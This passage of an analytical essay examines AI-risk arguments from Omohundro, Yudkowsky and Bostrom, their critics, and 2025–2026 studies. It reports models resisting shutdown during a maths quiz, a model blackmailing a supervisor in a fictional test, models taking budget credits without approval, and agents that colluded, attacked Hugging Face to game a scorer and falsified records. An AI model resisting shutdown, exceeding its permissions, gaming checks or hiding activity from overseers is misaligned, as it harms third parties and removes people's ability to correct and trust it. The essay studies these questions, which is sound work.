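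Suppose a machine divides 100 litres of water a day between a wheat field and a village, which now get 50 litres each, and its objective counts only wheat. Its best plan gives the village nothing. A weaker machine that can move only 5 litres reduces the village's share to 45. This is the same kind of damage, and the machine can do it without any model of itself, its off switch or the villagers. Russell's few sentences therefore contain two arguments, one that applies only to sufficiently capable machines and another that requires almost no capability.

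### What Caplan denied

In March 2016 Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan, who wasn't worried about AI, which of four statements he rejected. Caplan posted them with his answers on the blog EconLog.

| Yudkowsky's statement | Caplan's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence can serve any compact goal, so AIs aren't automatically nice | Agrees that they aren't automatically nice |
| 2. An AI needn't hate people to hurt them. One that wants paperclips will also want resources, and will hide this until it is almost certain to win | Agrees |
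| 3. AIs may gain ability very rapidly, or get very far ahead, or both | Disagrees |
| 4. Together, these make unfriendly AI a critical problem | Disagrees |

Large differences in ability are a separate premise here, and Caplan's answers show why the separation matters. He fully accepted instrumental convergence but still wasn't worried, because he thought Hanson had won the 2008 debate about whether one AI could get far ahead of everyone else. If Yudkowsky had combined the third statement with the second, he and Caplan might not have found out where they disagreed.

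The separation isn't complete, though. The second statement combines a simple wish for resources with perfect concealment until victory is nearly certain. Concealment takes far more ability than wanting resources, but Caplan answered both parts with a single "Agree".

Caplan also objected that Yudkowsky claimed only a "possibility" of rapid gains, which is true of nearly anything, and he wanted a probability with a date. Yudkowsky conceded that only probabilities matter. He wouldn't name a year, but he tied his prediction to a level of ability. He would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it were still going on two years after an AGI passed a no-holds-barred Turing test, in which a judge may spend an hour testing any human ability and still can't tell the machine from a person. He thought a machine would have to be strictly superhuman to pass.

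Caplan found the first statement too weak to worry anyone, since no creature is automatically nice. He wanted to replace it with the claim that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being *dangerously* un-nice, which he believed only because governments would build such AIs on purpose. A commenter, John, pointed out that the second statement, which Caplan had accepted, seems to imply that people could easily build them by accident. John is right if the AIs people build resemble paperclip maximizers, but none of the four statements includes that claim. The first is about which goals intelligence can serve, and the second is about what one kind of agent would do. The agency condition, which Karnofsky had challenged in 2012, was still not listed as a separate statement.

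### Sufficient for what?

Around this time Yudkowsky was also writing reference pages on AI alignment for Arbital, an online encyclopaedia. AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that it is a good idea to run. In *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) defined "sufficiently advanced", a phrase Omohundro had left open. An AI is sufficiently advanced when it is smart enough that people need to start thinking about the difficulty under discussion. In his example, people probably needn't worry about an AI trying to keep them from pressing its off switch "until the AI knows" that the switch exists and that pressing it would prevent the AI from achieving its other goals. Yudkowsky therefore states the onset condition explicitly, since "until" makes this knowledge necessary.

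By itself the definition is nearly circular, because it counts an AI as advanced enough to cause a problem once it can cause that problem. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives more detail by matching particular problems with the abilities that would produce them. An AI would need two abilities to resist being switched off. One is "big-picture strategic awareness", which includes knowing that it runs on a computer and will stop if someone switches the computer off. The other is choosing actions by their consequences across many fields of knowledge. Bees can build hives and beavers can build dams, but neither can study the other's work and design a honeycomb dam. Yudkowsky compared the AI of the time to bees and beavers, and thought it was nowhere near resisting shutdown.

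The page also separates abilities that matter in themselves from abilities that matter only in comparison with people.

| Problem | Ability that could produce it | Measured against people? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI resists being switched off | Strategic awareness, and choosing by consequences across fields | No |
| It hides facts about itself from its operators | Modelling other agents well enough to foresee that its programmers may get in its way | No |
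| It finds plans that nobody anticipated | Searching a complicated field more widely than people can | Yes |
| It manipulates its operators | Realistic models of human psychology | Yes |
| It wins a conflict from a weak position | Strongly superhuman skill with people or with materials | Yes |

The top two rows are onset conditions and the last is a harm condition. Arbital illustrates the harm condition with an AI that beats the world's combined military forces after starting with a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour lead. Such an AI would not need to be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. If it could predict how proteins fold, design new ones and work its way up to molecular nanotechnology, it would have a potentially decisive ability even if it were poor at everything else.

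Arbital treats chess programs better than Omohundro does. It says that if a system estimates how likely some result is given each action it might take, and picks the action that makes the result most likely, that is enough, other things being equal, for it to use any convergent strategy *within the range of actions it can effectively search*. That qualification already includes most of Broersen's 2018 objection about chess programs.

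The page also allows for a period in which an AI has a motive to resist shutdown but lacks the skill. It might understand the big picture roughly, but well enough to have reasons for resisting, before it can model things like mobile phones and internet security. This combines a low onset condition with a high harm condition, and Yudkowsky described it when he had no misbehaving system to explain. Such a period also supports the objection that a clumsy AI would give itself away before it could carry out a treacherous turn.

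Readers still found the page unclear about how powerful its AIs were. One unsigned commenter wrote that the author seems to equivocate, sometimes writing as if researchers should focus on extremely powerful agents and sometimes as if the main difficulties arise at intermediate levels, where AI is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The complaint is fair. The page begins by describing sufficiently advanced AIs as potent enough to make special safety ideas relevant and to be decisive on the scale of the world, but its main example is an AI that fumbles with its off switch, which is not decisive on that scale. Another commenter asked whether an AI really has to meet both tests, and the example suggests that it evidently doesn't.

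### Does consistency give a machine a goal?

Yudkowsky also returned to Omohundro's claim that advanced systems will come to behave like maximizers of expected utility. Armstrong and his co-authors had objected that an agent with inconsistent preferences needn't feel any pressure to make them consistent. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* doesn't assume that the agent feels this pressure, because its programmers, or training that rewards good results, can remove an inconsistency that worsens its results.

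One example uses an old puzzle about gambling. Many people would rather have \$1 million for certain than a 90% chance of \$5 million. Many of them would also rather have a 9% chance of \$5 million than a 10% chance of \$1 million. But the second pair of gambles is a one-in-ten chance of facing the first pair, since $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$.

Suppose a player with these preferences holds a 10% chance of \$1 million. She pays a penny to exchange it for a 9% chance of \$5 million. Somebody then rolls a ten-sided die to decide whether she stays in the game, and she does. She now prefers a certain \$1 million to a 90% chance of \$5 million, so she pays another penny to switch back. She has spent two pennies for nothing, and anyone optimizing her behaviour would notice the waste and remove it.

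"Sufficiently optimized" therefore has a fairly definite meaning, which is that people can no longer predict any large, wasteful inconsistency in the agent's behaviour. Yudkowsky distinguished this from being powerful. If developers ran fixed algorithms on an enormous amount of hardware and prevented the system from improving itself, it could be powerful and still inconsistent. On a related page he gave a 75% probability that an agent powerful enough to matter to humanity's survival will have undergone strong, general optimization. He also advised developers not to let their safety depend on an AI becoming consistent.

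Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, disputed the next step. In *Coherence Arguments Do Not Imply Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018), he pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to the history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to every other history. If the robot would keep twitching while someone reached for its off switch, this function favours that too. So one can't infer from an agent's consistency that it will protect itself, gather resources or pursue anything a person would recognise as a goal.

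In the discussion that followed, a reader objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed that every powerful agent must be consistent, and cited the caveat about fixed algorithms. That is true, but it doesn't answer Shah, whose argument applies even to agents that are consistent. Another of Arbital's examples shows the weakness in Yudkowsky's argument. A traveller with circular preferences spends \$150 on taxis and ends up where she started, which is a loss only on the page's assumption that she also cares about money. An agent can't waste anything unless there is something in the world it wants to keep. Yudkowsky's argument shows how optimization would sharpen goals that an agent already has, but not where those goals came from.

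Shah thought there were better reasons to expect goal-directed AI, mainly that people would find such systems useful and build them. This makes the agency condition a prediction about what developers will build, as it had become in the 2012 argument about tools.

### The machine in the examples

Other critics thought the early writers had an unusual kind of machine in mind. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore argued that the frightening examples depended on a design he called "Canonical Logical AI". Such a system stores its knowledge as explicit statements, assigns a number to every state of the world, and treats every conclusion it reaches as certain. He contrasted it with designs in which huge numbers of small elements adjust to one another until they roughly satisfy many weak constraints. He thought a system of this second kind would check its plans against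 everything it knew, so no single badly worded goal could ruin it. He counted the world's roughly seven billion people as working general intelligences of the second kind, and said there were none of the logical kind.

This is partly wrong as an account of the texts. Omohundro listed neural networks among the designs he meant to cover, and the AI that tiles the galaxy with smiles gets its mistaken idea of happiness from a trained network. Loosemore quotes Omohundro's prediction in full, including its opening words, "Without special precautions". He then drops that condition and says Omohundro believes that every AI will turn into a psychopath "no matter how well it is designed".

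His other objection uses the harm condition against the argument. He argues that an AI intelligent enough to be unstoppable must also be intelligent enough to see that wiring people's brains for pleasure isn't what its makers meant by happiness. If so, the scenario can't arise at the only level of ability where it would matter. Yudkowsky had answered in 2011 that an AI won't compare its code with its makers' intentions unless something in the code makes it do so, and that even an AI designed to satisfy its programmers might do it by rewiring their brains.

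Loosemore asks why an AI that must check with its programmers would rewire their brains without asking first. He says it would do so only if its designer had ranked efficiency above the check. He is right that a designer could put the check first, but the AI would then have to recognise everything that needs permission, including ways of influencing the programmers that they hadn't thought to forbid. Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, summarised the general reply in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. High intelligence would let an AI understand its makers' intentions, but it would act on them only if its goals gave it a reason to.

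Goertzel complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treated the dangers of reward maximizers as dangers of AI in general. People have goals too, he wrote, but those goals shift constantly and have only limited influence on what people do. His own project, OpenCog, has explicit goals by design, but he expected them to guide the system without rigorously driving it. Muehlhauser and Helm had already said that they meant maximizers of a utility function over states of the world, not reward maximizers, but Goertzel rejected the utility-maximizer model too.

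He also asked what share of possible minds Bostrom's "broad spectrum" of agents covers, and suggested that 90%, 10%, 1% or 0.01% would fit the wording equally well. Nobody knew enough to choose. This is a good objection to treating convergence as a forecast, because developers could learn little about the mind they were building from a thesis that holds for one possible mind in ten thousand.

His argument about competition is less successful. An AI that protects its goals can build only successors that share them, so it may lose to an AI that is free to build the strongest successor it can. If he is right, competition would work against one of Omohundro's drives, the protection of goals. But the winners would still be good at acquiring power and resources, so they could still endanger anyone in their way.

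In 2015 Goertzel, a critic of the argument, doubted that a treacherous turn was especially likely and proposed testing this with simulations and experiments on AIs below human level. Researchers could study under what conditions the AIs behave well and then turn on people, and whether a closer relationship with their makers makes a difference.

K. Eric Drexler, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, made the most developed case against expecting a single agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He accepted that AI could come to surpass people at every task, including AI research, but expected it to do so as a collection of services, each with a bounded job and limited time and resources. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might develop better services. The whole collection could improve very quickly even though no part of it had improvement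 as a long-term goal. A service with a small task and a deadline would also have little reason to acquire more resources. Drexler thus accepted nearly all the power that the early writers had predicted and questioned only whether it would take the form of an agent. Gwern's 2016 argument about the advantages of agents had already given a reason to think that people wouldn't stop at services, though Drexler never claimed that nobody would build a dangerous agent.

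### A robot and a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) deals instead with accidents in ordinary machine learning. Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues wrote it while working at Google Brain, OpenAI and universities. Their running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera. It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or behave badly in a building unlike the one it trained in. Its owners can't supervise everything it does, so it also has to learn from occasional feedback.

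The robot that knocks over a vase is a household example of Russell's point about neglected variables. Amodei and his co-authors weren't trying to show that humanity would die, so they didn't need a condition about harm on that scale, and they wrote that one needn't invoke extreme scenarios to discuss accidents productively. They kept a form of the agency condition, because the robot still has to pursue an objective. Their five problems don't include resistance to shutdown, the drive that Omohundro's argument is best known for. Someone who had read only this paper would expect small versions of these failures in existing systems and expect them to matter more as developers gave machines more autonomy.

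### What criticism changed

Hanson probably did more than any other critic to get the harm condition stated explicitly. Yudkowsky had always thought that power mattered, but after their 2008 debate he listed rapid gains in ability as a separate thesis to defend, and by 2016 it was a numbered statement that Caplan could reject.

Later critics asked whether AI's gains in ability had to be sudden. In a 2018 talk, *How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel of Bostrom's institute said that the classic arguments used loosely defined concepts and thought experiments whose connection with real systems was unclear. He also thought that if AI advanced gradually, people might notice and correct problems while they were still small. In *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski found that some proponents had already changed their argument. Bostrom had combined misaligned goals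 with a sudden jump in ability. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace kept the misaligned goals but dropped the jump, arguing that people could also lose control of the future gradually. They had replaced a condition rather than stated it more clearly. Adamczewski asked those who worried about AI to make clear which argument persuaded them.

The evidence that criticism produced the onset condition is weaker. The Arbital pages don't present the condition as a reply to anyone, and it follows naturally from trying to list which abilities cause which problems.

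The agency condition had the opposite history. It drew plenty of criticism but changed little. MIRI's *Four Background Claims* was meant to make explicit what its author normally left in the background, yet it starts from humans' "very general ability to solve problems and achieve goals", which includes goals in the description of intelligence before machines are mentioned. Karnofsky in 2012 and Grace in 2022 did list the claim that AI will have goals separately, but both were setting out the argument in order to criticize it.

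## Do these texts license setting aside evidence from today's AI systems?

The early writers relied on at least five different levels of ability. People can recognise some of these levels in a system well before it does serious harm, and others only afterwards, if at all.

| What the system can do | Who relies on it | Can people check it before a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Model its own shutdown | Omohundro on self-protection; Arbital on the off switch | Yes. They can mention a shutdown in some runs and not in others, and see whether the system behaves differently |
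| Improve itself | Omohundro in 2007; MIRI in its five theses | Mostly. Developers can measure how much of the work on its successor a system does, but not whether the gains will run away |
| Outwit its overseers | Bostrom on the treacherous turn; Yudkowsky on plans nobody can check | Partly. Failed attempts are visible, but successful ones are visible only to somebody who knows more than the overseers |
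| Gain a decisive advantage | Bostrom on doom | Not directly. People can test ingredients such as hacking, but only a takeover would settle it |
| Act optimally | Turner and colleagues; Benson-Tilsen and Soares | In a tiny artificial world, yes. In the real world nobody could tell |

Suppose someone claims that AIs turn on people once they are strong enough to win, and that the only sign of being strong enough is having won. Then an AI that behaves well is too weak to count as evidence, and so is an AI that attacks people and loses. Nothing observed before the catastrophe can support or refute the claim.

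None of the early arguments is limited to powerful systems at every step. Bostrom's argument for catastrophe assumes a decisive advantage, but it also assumes that AIs end up with goals their makers didn't want, and people can look for such goals in much weaker systems. Omohundro's claim about self-protection requires only the ability in the top row of the table.

Researchers are limited in the evidence they can gather near the bottom of the table. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation on whether each measured what it was supposed to measure, covered all of it, and would carry over to real use. No study did well on the last criterion. Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's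 quality, not a probability. They think responsible researchers may never be able to do much better for the most dangerous properties. For example, a fully realistic test of whether an AI can escape would risk letting it escape.

They add that their findings don't disconfirm the theory, partly because the dangerous behaviour "may emerge at capability levels beyond those yet tested". That is a fair point about a decisive advantage, but a poor reason to exempt from today's evidence the claim that a system with a goal and a little foresight will try to stay switched on, because researchers can test that claim now.

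One of their ratings might suggest otherwise, since they judged situational awareness, which includes what a system knows about itself, "weakly implausible" in models available up to mid-2025. But a model doesn't have to work out for itself that it runs on a computer if its instructions say that a shutdown is coming.

### Thirteen models and a maths quiz

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad describes what he considers the most comprehensive test of this kind, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They had thirteen leading language models work through a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, they told each model that its next request would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

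The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they explained that this applied even in the middle of a task, and to 2% when they said that it took priority over any other instruction.

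So the models plainly used what they knew about the shutdown. The best alternative to the explanation that they wanted to survive is that they had conflicting orders. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the reasoning of the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same kind of test. The team concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal, and found that the resistance vanished once the prompt gave shutdown priority. According to Thorstad, the team also eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, and also did so by giving a reason for the shutdown. The reason was that the model would be wiped and replaced with a better one, which should have increased the resistance if the models had been afraid of dying.

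This is strong evidence against a survival instinct, but Omohundro's argument never relied on one. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems does so for the same reason as his chess robot. The DeepMind result also shows that people could counteract the tendency in these models with a sentence or two, whereas Omohundro hadn't said how hard that would be.

Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from the quiz. It is a single study of a single task, nearly all the stubborn resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions eliminated the rest. He also points out that nobody was in danger. An agent might have several goals, including people's welfare, so it might ignore a shutdown that interrupts a quiz but accept one that prevents a disaster. That is a real possibility, and researchers could test it in simulation. But if they insisted on evidence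 from *actual* situations in which an AI's actions would lead to catastrophe, they could identify those situations only by seeing whether catastrophe followed. People could use that threshold to dismiss evidence against a reassuring conclusion as easily as evidence against an alarming one.

Anthropic published a more dramatic test when it released Claude 4 in 2025. As Thorstad describes it, the model had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

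The obvious worry about this result is that the model was role-playing. An inbox containing both a deadline and a guilty secret resembles the setup of a story, and the model was trained on many stories. Uuk and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the studies of deception, in which models may have been matching a pattern under artificial prompts. The result still matters, because a model that blackmails people whenever its situation resembles a thriller could do harm. But the possibility of role-play makes it hard to say whether the model was pursuing a goal.

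### When the official way is blocked

Researchers have since tried to remove both problems. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven tasks that a remote office worker might do. In one, the model has to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It can follow the official route by scaling the service down or asking for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval. Nothing in the prompt suggests taking the credits. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

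The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. How often they took it depended on the version.

| Change to the task | Change in how often models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| The official way no longer works | Up 15.7 percentage points (from 4 to 37 runs out of 210) |
| The rules permit the shortcut | Up 6.2 points |
| The rules are vague about it | Up 4.8 points |
| The prompt calls the job critical | No change |
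| The prompt adds an existential threat to a critical job | Down 0.5 points |
| The permitted shortcut no longer helps with the job | Down 7.6 points |

The models responded to whether the shortcut was useful, as we would expect from the instrumental convergence thesis. If they had been acting out a drama, they should have responded to the dramatic prompts, and they did not. The thesis can also explain why raising the stakes had no effect. When the official way was open, models finished the job 98.9% of the time, so the shortcut could add very little, however important the job was.

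The details are more reassuring than the pattern. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. In one version of the budget task, the official way left a shortfall of 500 credits. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out afterwards, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. A closer audit supported 83 cases, and in 74 of them the model had tried the official way first.

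Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that any model was planning against its users. They don't claim to have confirmed the thesis, because they recorded what the models did and not why. Their tasks were also short and had no real victims. In a follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy reduced the number of runs with shortcuts from 13 of 18 to 4.

*SysAdmin* (2026), a test built around system administration, produced an even lower figure. A language model acting as judge flagged power-seeking in 1.82% of runs. When people checked 51 of the flagged runs, they agreed with the judge on 40 and considered the other 11 harmless.

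By 2026 there was decent evidence both that some models break rules when doing so helps with a task and that most models usually don't. Neither finding depends on a model being able to outwit its developers, let alone defeat humanity.

### What the agents did at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises attacked a real company, Hugging Face. Many of the exercises could not be solved in the intended way. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack,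 apparently mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make it pass them on exercises they couldn't solve.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. The investigators' report a month later contradicts the first claim. According to the report, agents realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the group to cheat.

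The Hugging Face incident bears on several rows of the table. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some agents stopped reasoning about their own exercises and began pursuing access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is among the closest documented behaviours in language models to what Omohundro called resource acquisition, and it appeared in agents that were nowhere near dominating the world.

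The evidence on self-preservation went the other way. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, and some crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the others. Goal-seeking systems don't always have a reason to preserve themselves. Bostrom had argued that an agent needn't care about the particular machine it runs on if others will carry on with the same goal. The volunteers also tended to have little to lose. Recruiters among the agents looked for those that had nearly used up their budgets or believed the scorer would fail them anyway.

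The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained falsified entries, all of them obvious small tests as far as they could see. Whenever they saw an agent give a reason, it was trying to fool the automatic scorer, not a person. Yet people missed most of the activity for two months. OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May. One of its teams noticed some of the activity later that month, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't know what it meant, and the alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July. Whether a system can outwit its overseers evidently depends a good deal on the overseers. These agents got past theirs without setting out to deceive them, and Bostrom's story of a patient, brilliant deceiver doesn't prepare readers for that.

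The agents were also far from optimal. Most of them had already got the right answers by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the scorer would check their methods, but OpenAI's version didn't. The attack did not improve their scores at all.

The most serious rival explanation is that training produced the behaviour. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then rewarded those attempts. It believes that the unauthorised messages grew out of training agents to work in teams. If training is the full explanation, selection explains what the agents did, as it does for Omohundro's insects. But the agents' written reasoning suggests that they also thought about means and ends, so both explanations may be partly right.

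Wijk and colleagues didn't try to settle this, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. They couldn't run the main model themselves. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and some of the attacking agents were copies of the same model. According to the news site The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would require rerunning the models in similar situations, searching the training data, and removing parts of it to see whether the behaviour changes.

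### Was the limit always there?

People who defend the early writers say that none of this behaviour, good or bad, comes from AI as powerful as the kind the arguments were about. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in their 2025 book, in a passage that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu quote. They say that AI isn't powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals until some point, after which an AI that tried would succeed. In their view, engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work the first time after it.

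The documents support this defence better than its critics allow. Yudkowsky's smile-seeking AI and Bostrom's treacherous one both behave well while they are weak, and the two writers described them years before there were well-behaved chatbots to explain. If the claim is that a powerful AI with the wrong goal would cause a catastrophe, it was limited to powerful systems from the start.

Yudkowsky and Soares might also say that their reason for discounting friendly chatbots has never depended on the chatbots being weak. They call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because developers train them to imitate people and then to sound helpful, which includes saying that they are here to serve.

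The critics' best case concerns a different claim, that it is hard to specify human values in a form a machine can use. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, separates this problem from that of making the machine care about those values, and argues that MIRI's writers used to say both were hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, he used the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI.

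Barnett points out that GPT-4 doesn't flood the room. It generally does what people mean, not just what they say, and when asked which of two outcomes is better, it answers about as sensibly as most people would. He thinks this solves much of the first part of the problem, even if GPT-4 cares about nothing.

In Barnett's summary, which he admits is rough, MIRI's side replies that the argument was always about whether an AI would care. The title of Bensinger's 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, seems to support that reply, but Barnett reads the essay as a warning about specification as well. On his reading, the genie cares very much about the goal its programmers wrote down but not about what they meant, and the damage comes from their having written down the wrong goal.

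Barnett is right about this, and restricting the arguments to systems above some capability threshold doesn't answer him. The claim was that people would find it hard to get human values into a usable form before they had a superintelligence, so systems from before that point are the right ones to test it on. Barnett guesses that MIRI expected machines to learn to understand language only just before they became generally intelligent, when it would be too late to use the ability. In 2010, when somebody remarked that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, Yudkowsky answered "Well said." Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would get as good at language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and called it an update to some of their models.

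A defender can still use a threshold in a narrower argument. In the story of the Outcome Pump, the wish for the mother to be far from the building worked well when the device was weak and killed her when it was strong. GPT-4 has had to judge outcomes that ordinary people think of. Nobody knows how reliable its judgements would be if a far more powerful system searched for the outcome they rated highest, and approval from millions of users doesn't settle that. Barnett replies that Yudkowsky set average human judgement as the standard, since the wish in the story was supposed to capture the judgements that "you would make". Barnett seems right about the standard in the story, but that doesn't show that meeting it would be safe.

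Some criticism applies however capable the AI is. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute the argument that AIs will probably scheme because schemers could have a wide variety of goals, while non-schemers must have harmless ones. If it is a mistake to treat each possible goal as equally likely to result from training, it remains a mistake for more intelligent systems. Replying that today's systems are too weak therefore wouldn't answer this criticism.

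People also add limits that the early writers didn't set. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) says that theories like Omohundro's mainly address agents trained by reinforcement learning. Omohundro set no such limit, and it wouldn't exclude the main model in the July incident anyway, because OpenAI had trained that model by reinforcement learning.

*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, mentions a review that had found no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking. It attributes this to systems that were probably "not yet sophisticated enough", rather than to a mistake in the theory. That may be correct, but the paper doesn't specify what the systems were too unsophisticated to do. The maths quiz suggests that they could foresee their own shutdown. If they were instead too unsophisticated to expect to win, we would still need a way to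 tell when that had changed.

### Counting good and bad behaviour the same way

Barnett and his co-authors object most sharply that Yudkowsky and Soares discount language models' good behavior but cite their bad behavior. The book's online supplement lists six kinds of misconduct, including the blackmail test, cheating on coding tasks, and chatbots that encouraged people's delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these "look just like" what their theory of alien drives predicts.

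As with the light lorries on the bridge, misconduct by weak systems can't show that a *powerful* AI with the wrong goal would destroy us, or that *only* powerful AIs are dangerous. It can support the claim that training gives AIs goals that nobody chose. Because that claim is about training, it applies to a chatbot as much as to a superintelligence, so a chatbot that reliably does what its makers wanted must count against it.

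Bad behaviour can be given more weight, up to a point. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 60% chance that her AI is friendly, a 20% chance that it has a harmful goal and is too clumsy to hide it, and a 20% chance that it has a harmful goal and hides it perfectly. A friendly AI and a harmful one that hides its goal each pass her test 99% of the time. A clumsy harmful one passes 80% of the time.

| | Friendly | Harmful and clumsy | Harmful and shrewd |
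|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| After one failure | 12.5% | 83% | 4% |
| After ten passes | 73% | 3% | 24% |

She learns much more from a single failure than from a single pass, so Yudkowsky and Soares are entitled to take failures seriously. But passes add up, and if we ignore the shrewd AI, about fourteen of them would cancel one failure. Someone who counts the 86 runs in which models took a shortcut therefore also has to count the 1,594 in which they didn't.

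The last column is a problem for both sides. No number of passes makes a shrewd AI less likely relative to a friendly one, so the critics can't rule out a shrewd AI by pointing to millions of pleasant conversations. Barnett and his co-authors compare the suspicion to wondering whether a colleague who brings in home-made cookies is trying to poison the office. We dismiss that thought because we know a lot about colleagues from other sources, and very few of them are poisoners. People disagree about whether the same is true of AIs.

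But a failure makes the shrewd AI less likely, because a shrewd AI wouldn't have failed. A model that was caught blackmailing a supervisor is therefore no support for someone who mainly fears perfect concealment. It can support a different worry, such as that a clumsy AI today will have successors with similar goals and more skill. That worry is reasonable, and it makes good behaviour relevant again, because evidence that today's AI doesn't have such goals is then also evidence about its successors.

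The critics also treat evidence unevenly. Barnett and his co-authors treat the improvement in language models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence that people can make AI safer by finding and fixing problems. They then set aside the six kinds of misconduct as rare and "distinctly human". Rarity is a fair point, and the 5.1% and 1.82% rates support it for ordinary office tasks. Resemblance to human behaviour is a much weaker reason to dismiss the misconduct. Plenty of humans have seized power when they could, and the early arguments don't depend on whether a machine's reasons for doing so would seem strange to us. Human-like behaviour should therefore count as evidence when it is blackmail as well as when it is helpful.

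They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict that we catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever do. The early texts don't predict this for weak systems. Bostrom describes an AI that hides its plotting, and Shulman describes one that doesn't attack when it expects to lose.

Their stronger argument is that AIs will pass through a long middle period in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and that people will learn from what goes wrong. They published this eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, which looks very much like an event from such a period. Agents caused real damage, people stopped them, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and announced stricter safeguards. Bostrom would reply that developers may have taught the next model only to avoid the particular behaviour they caught.

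Both sides can therefore agree on a test that doesn't require waiting for a superintelligence. If OpenAI trains a model not to join attacks like this one, investigators can test it in situations the training didn't include, with different kinds of impossible tasks and tempting shortcuts. It would be evidence for Barnett and his co-authors if the model behaved just as well there, and evidence for Bostrom if it behaved well only in situations like those it was trained on.
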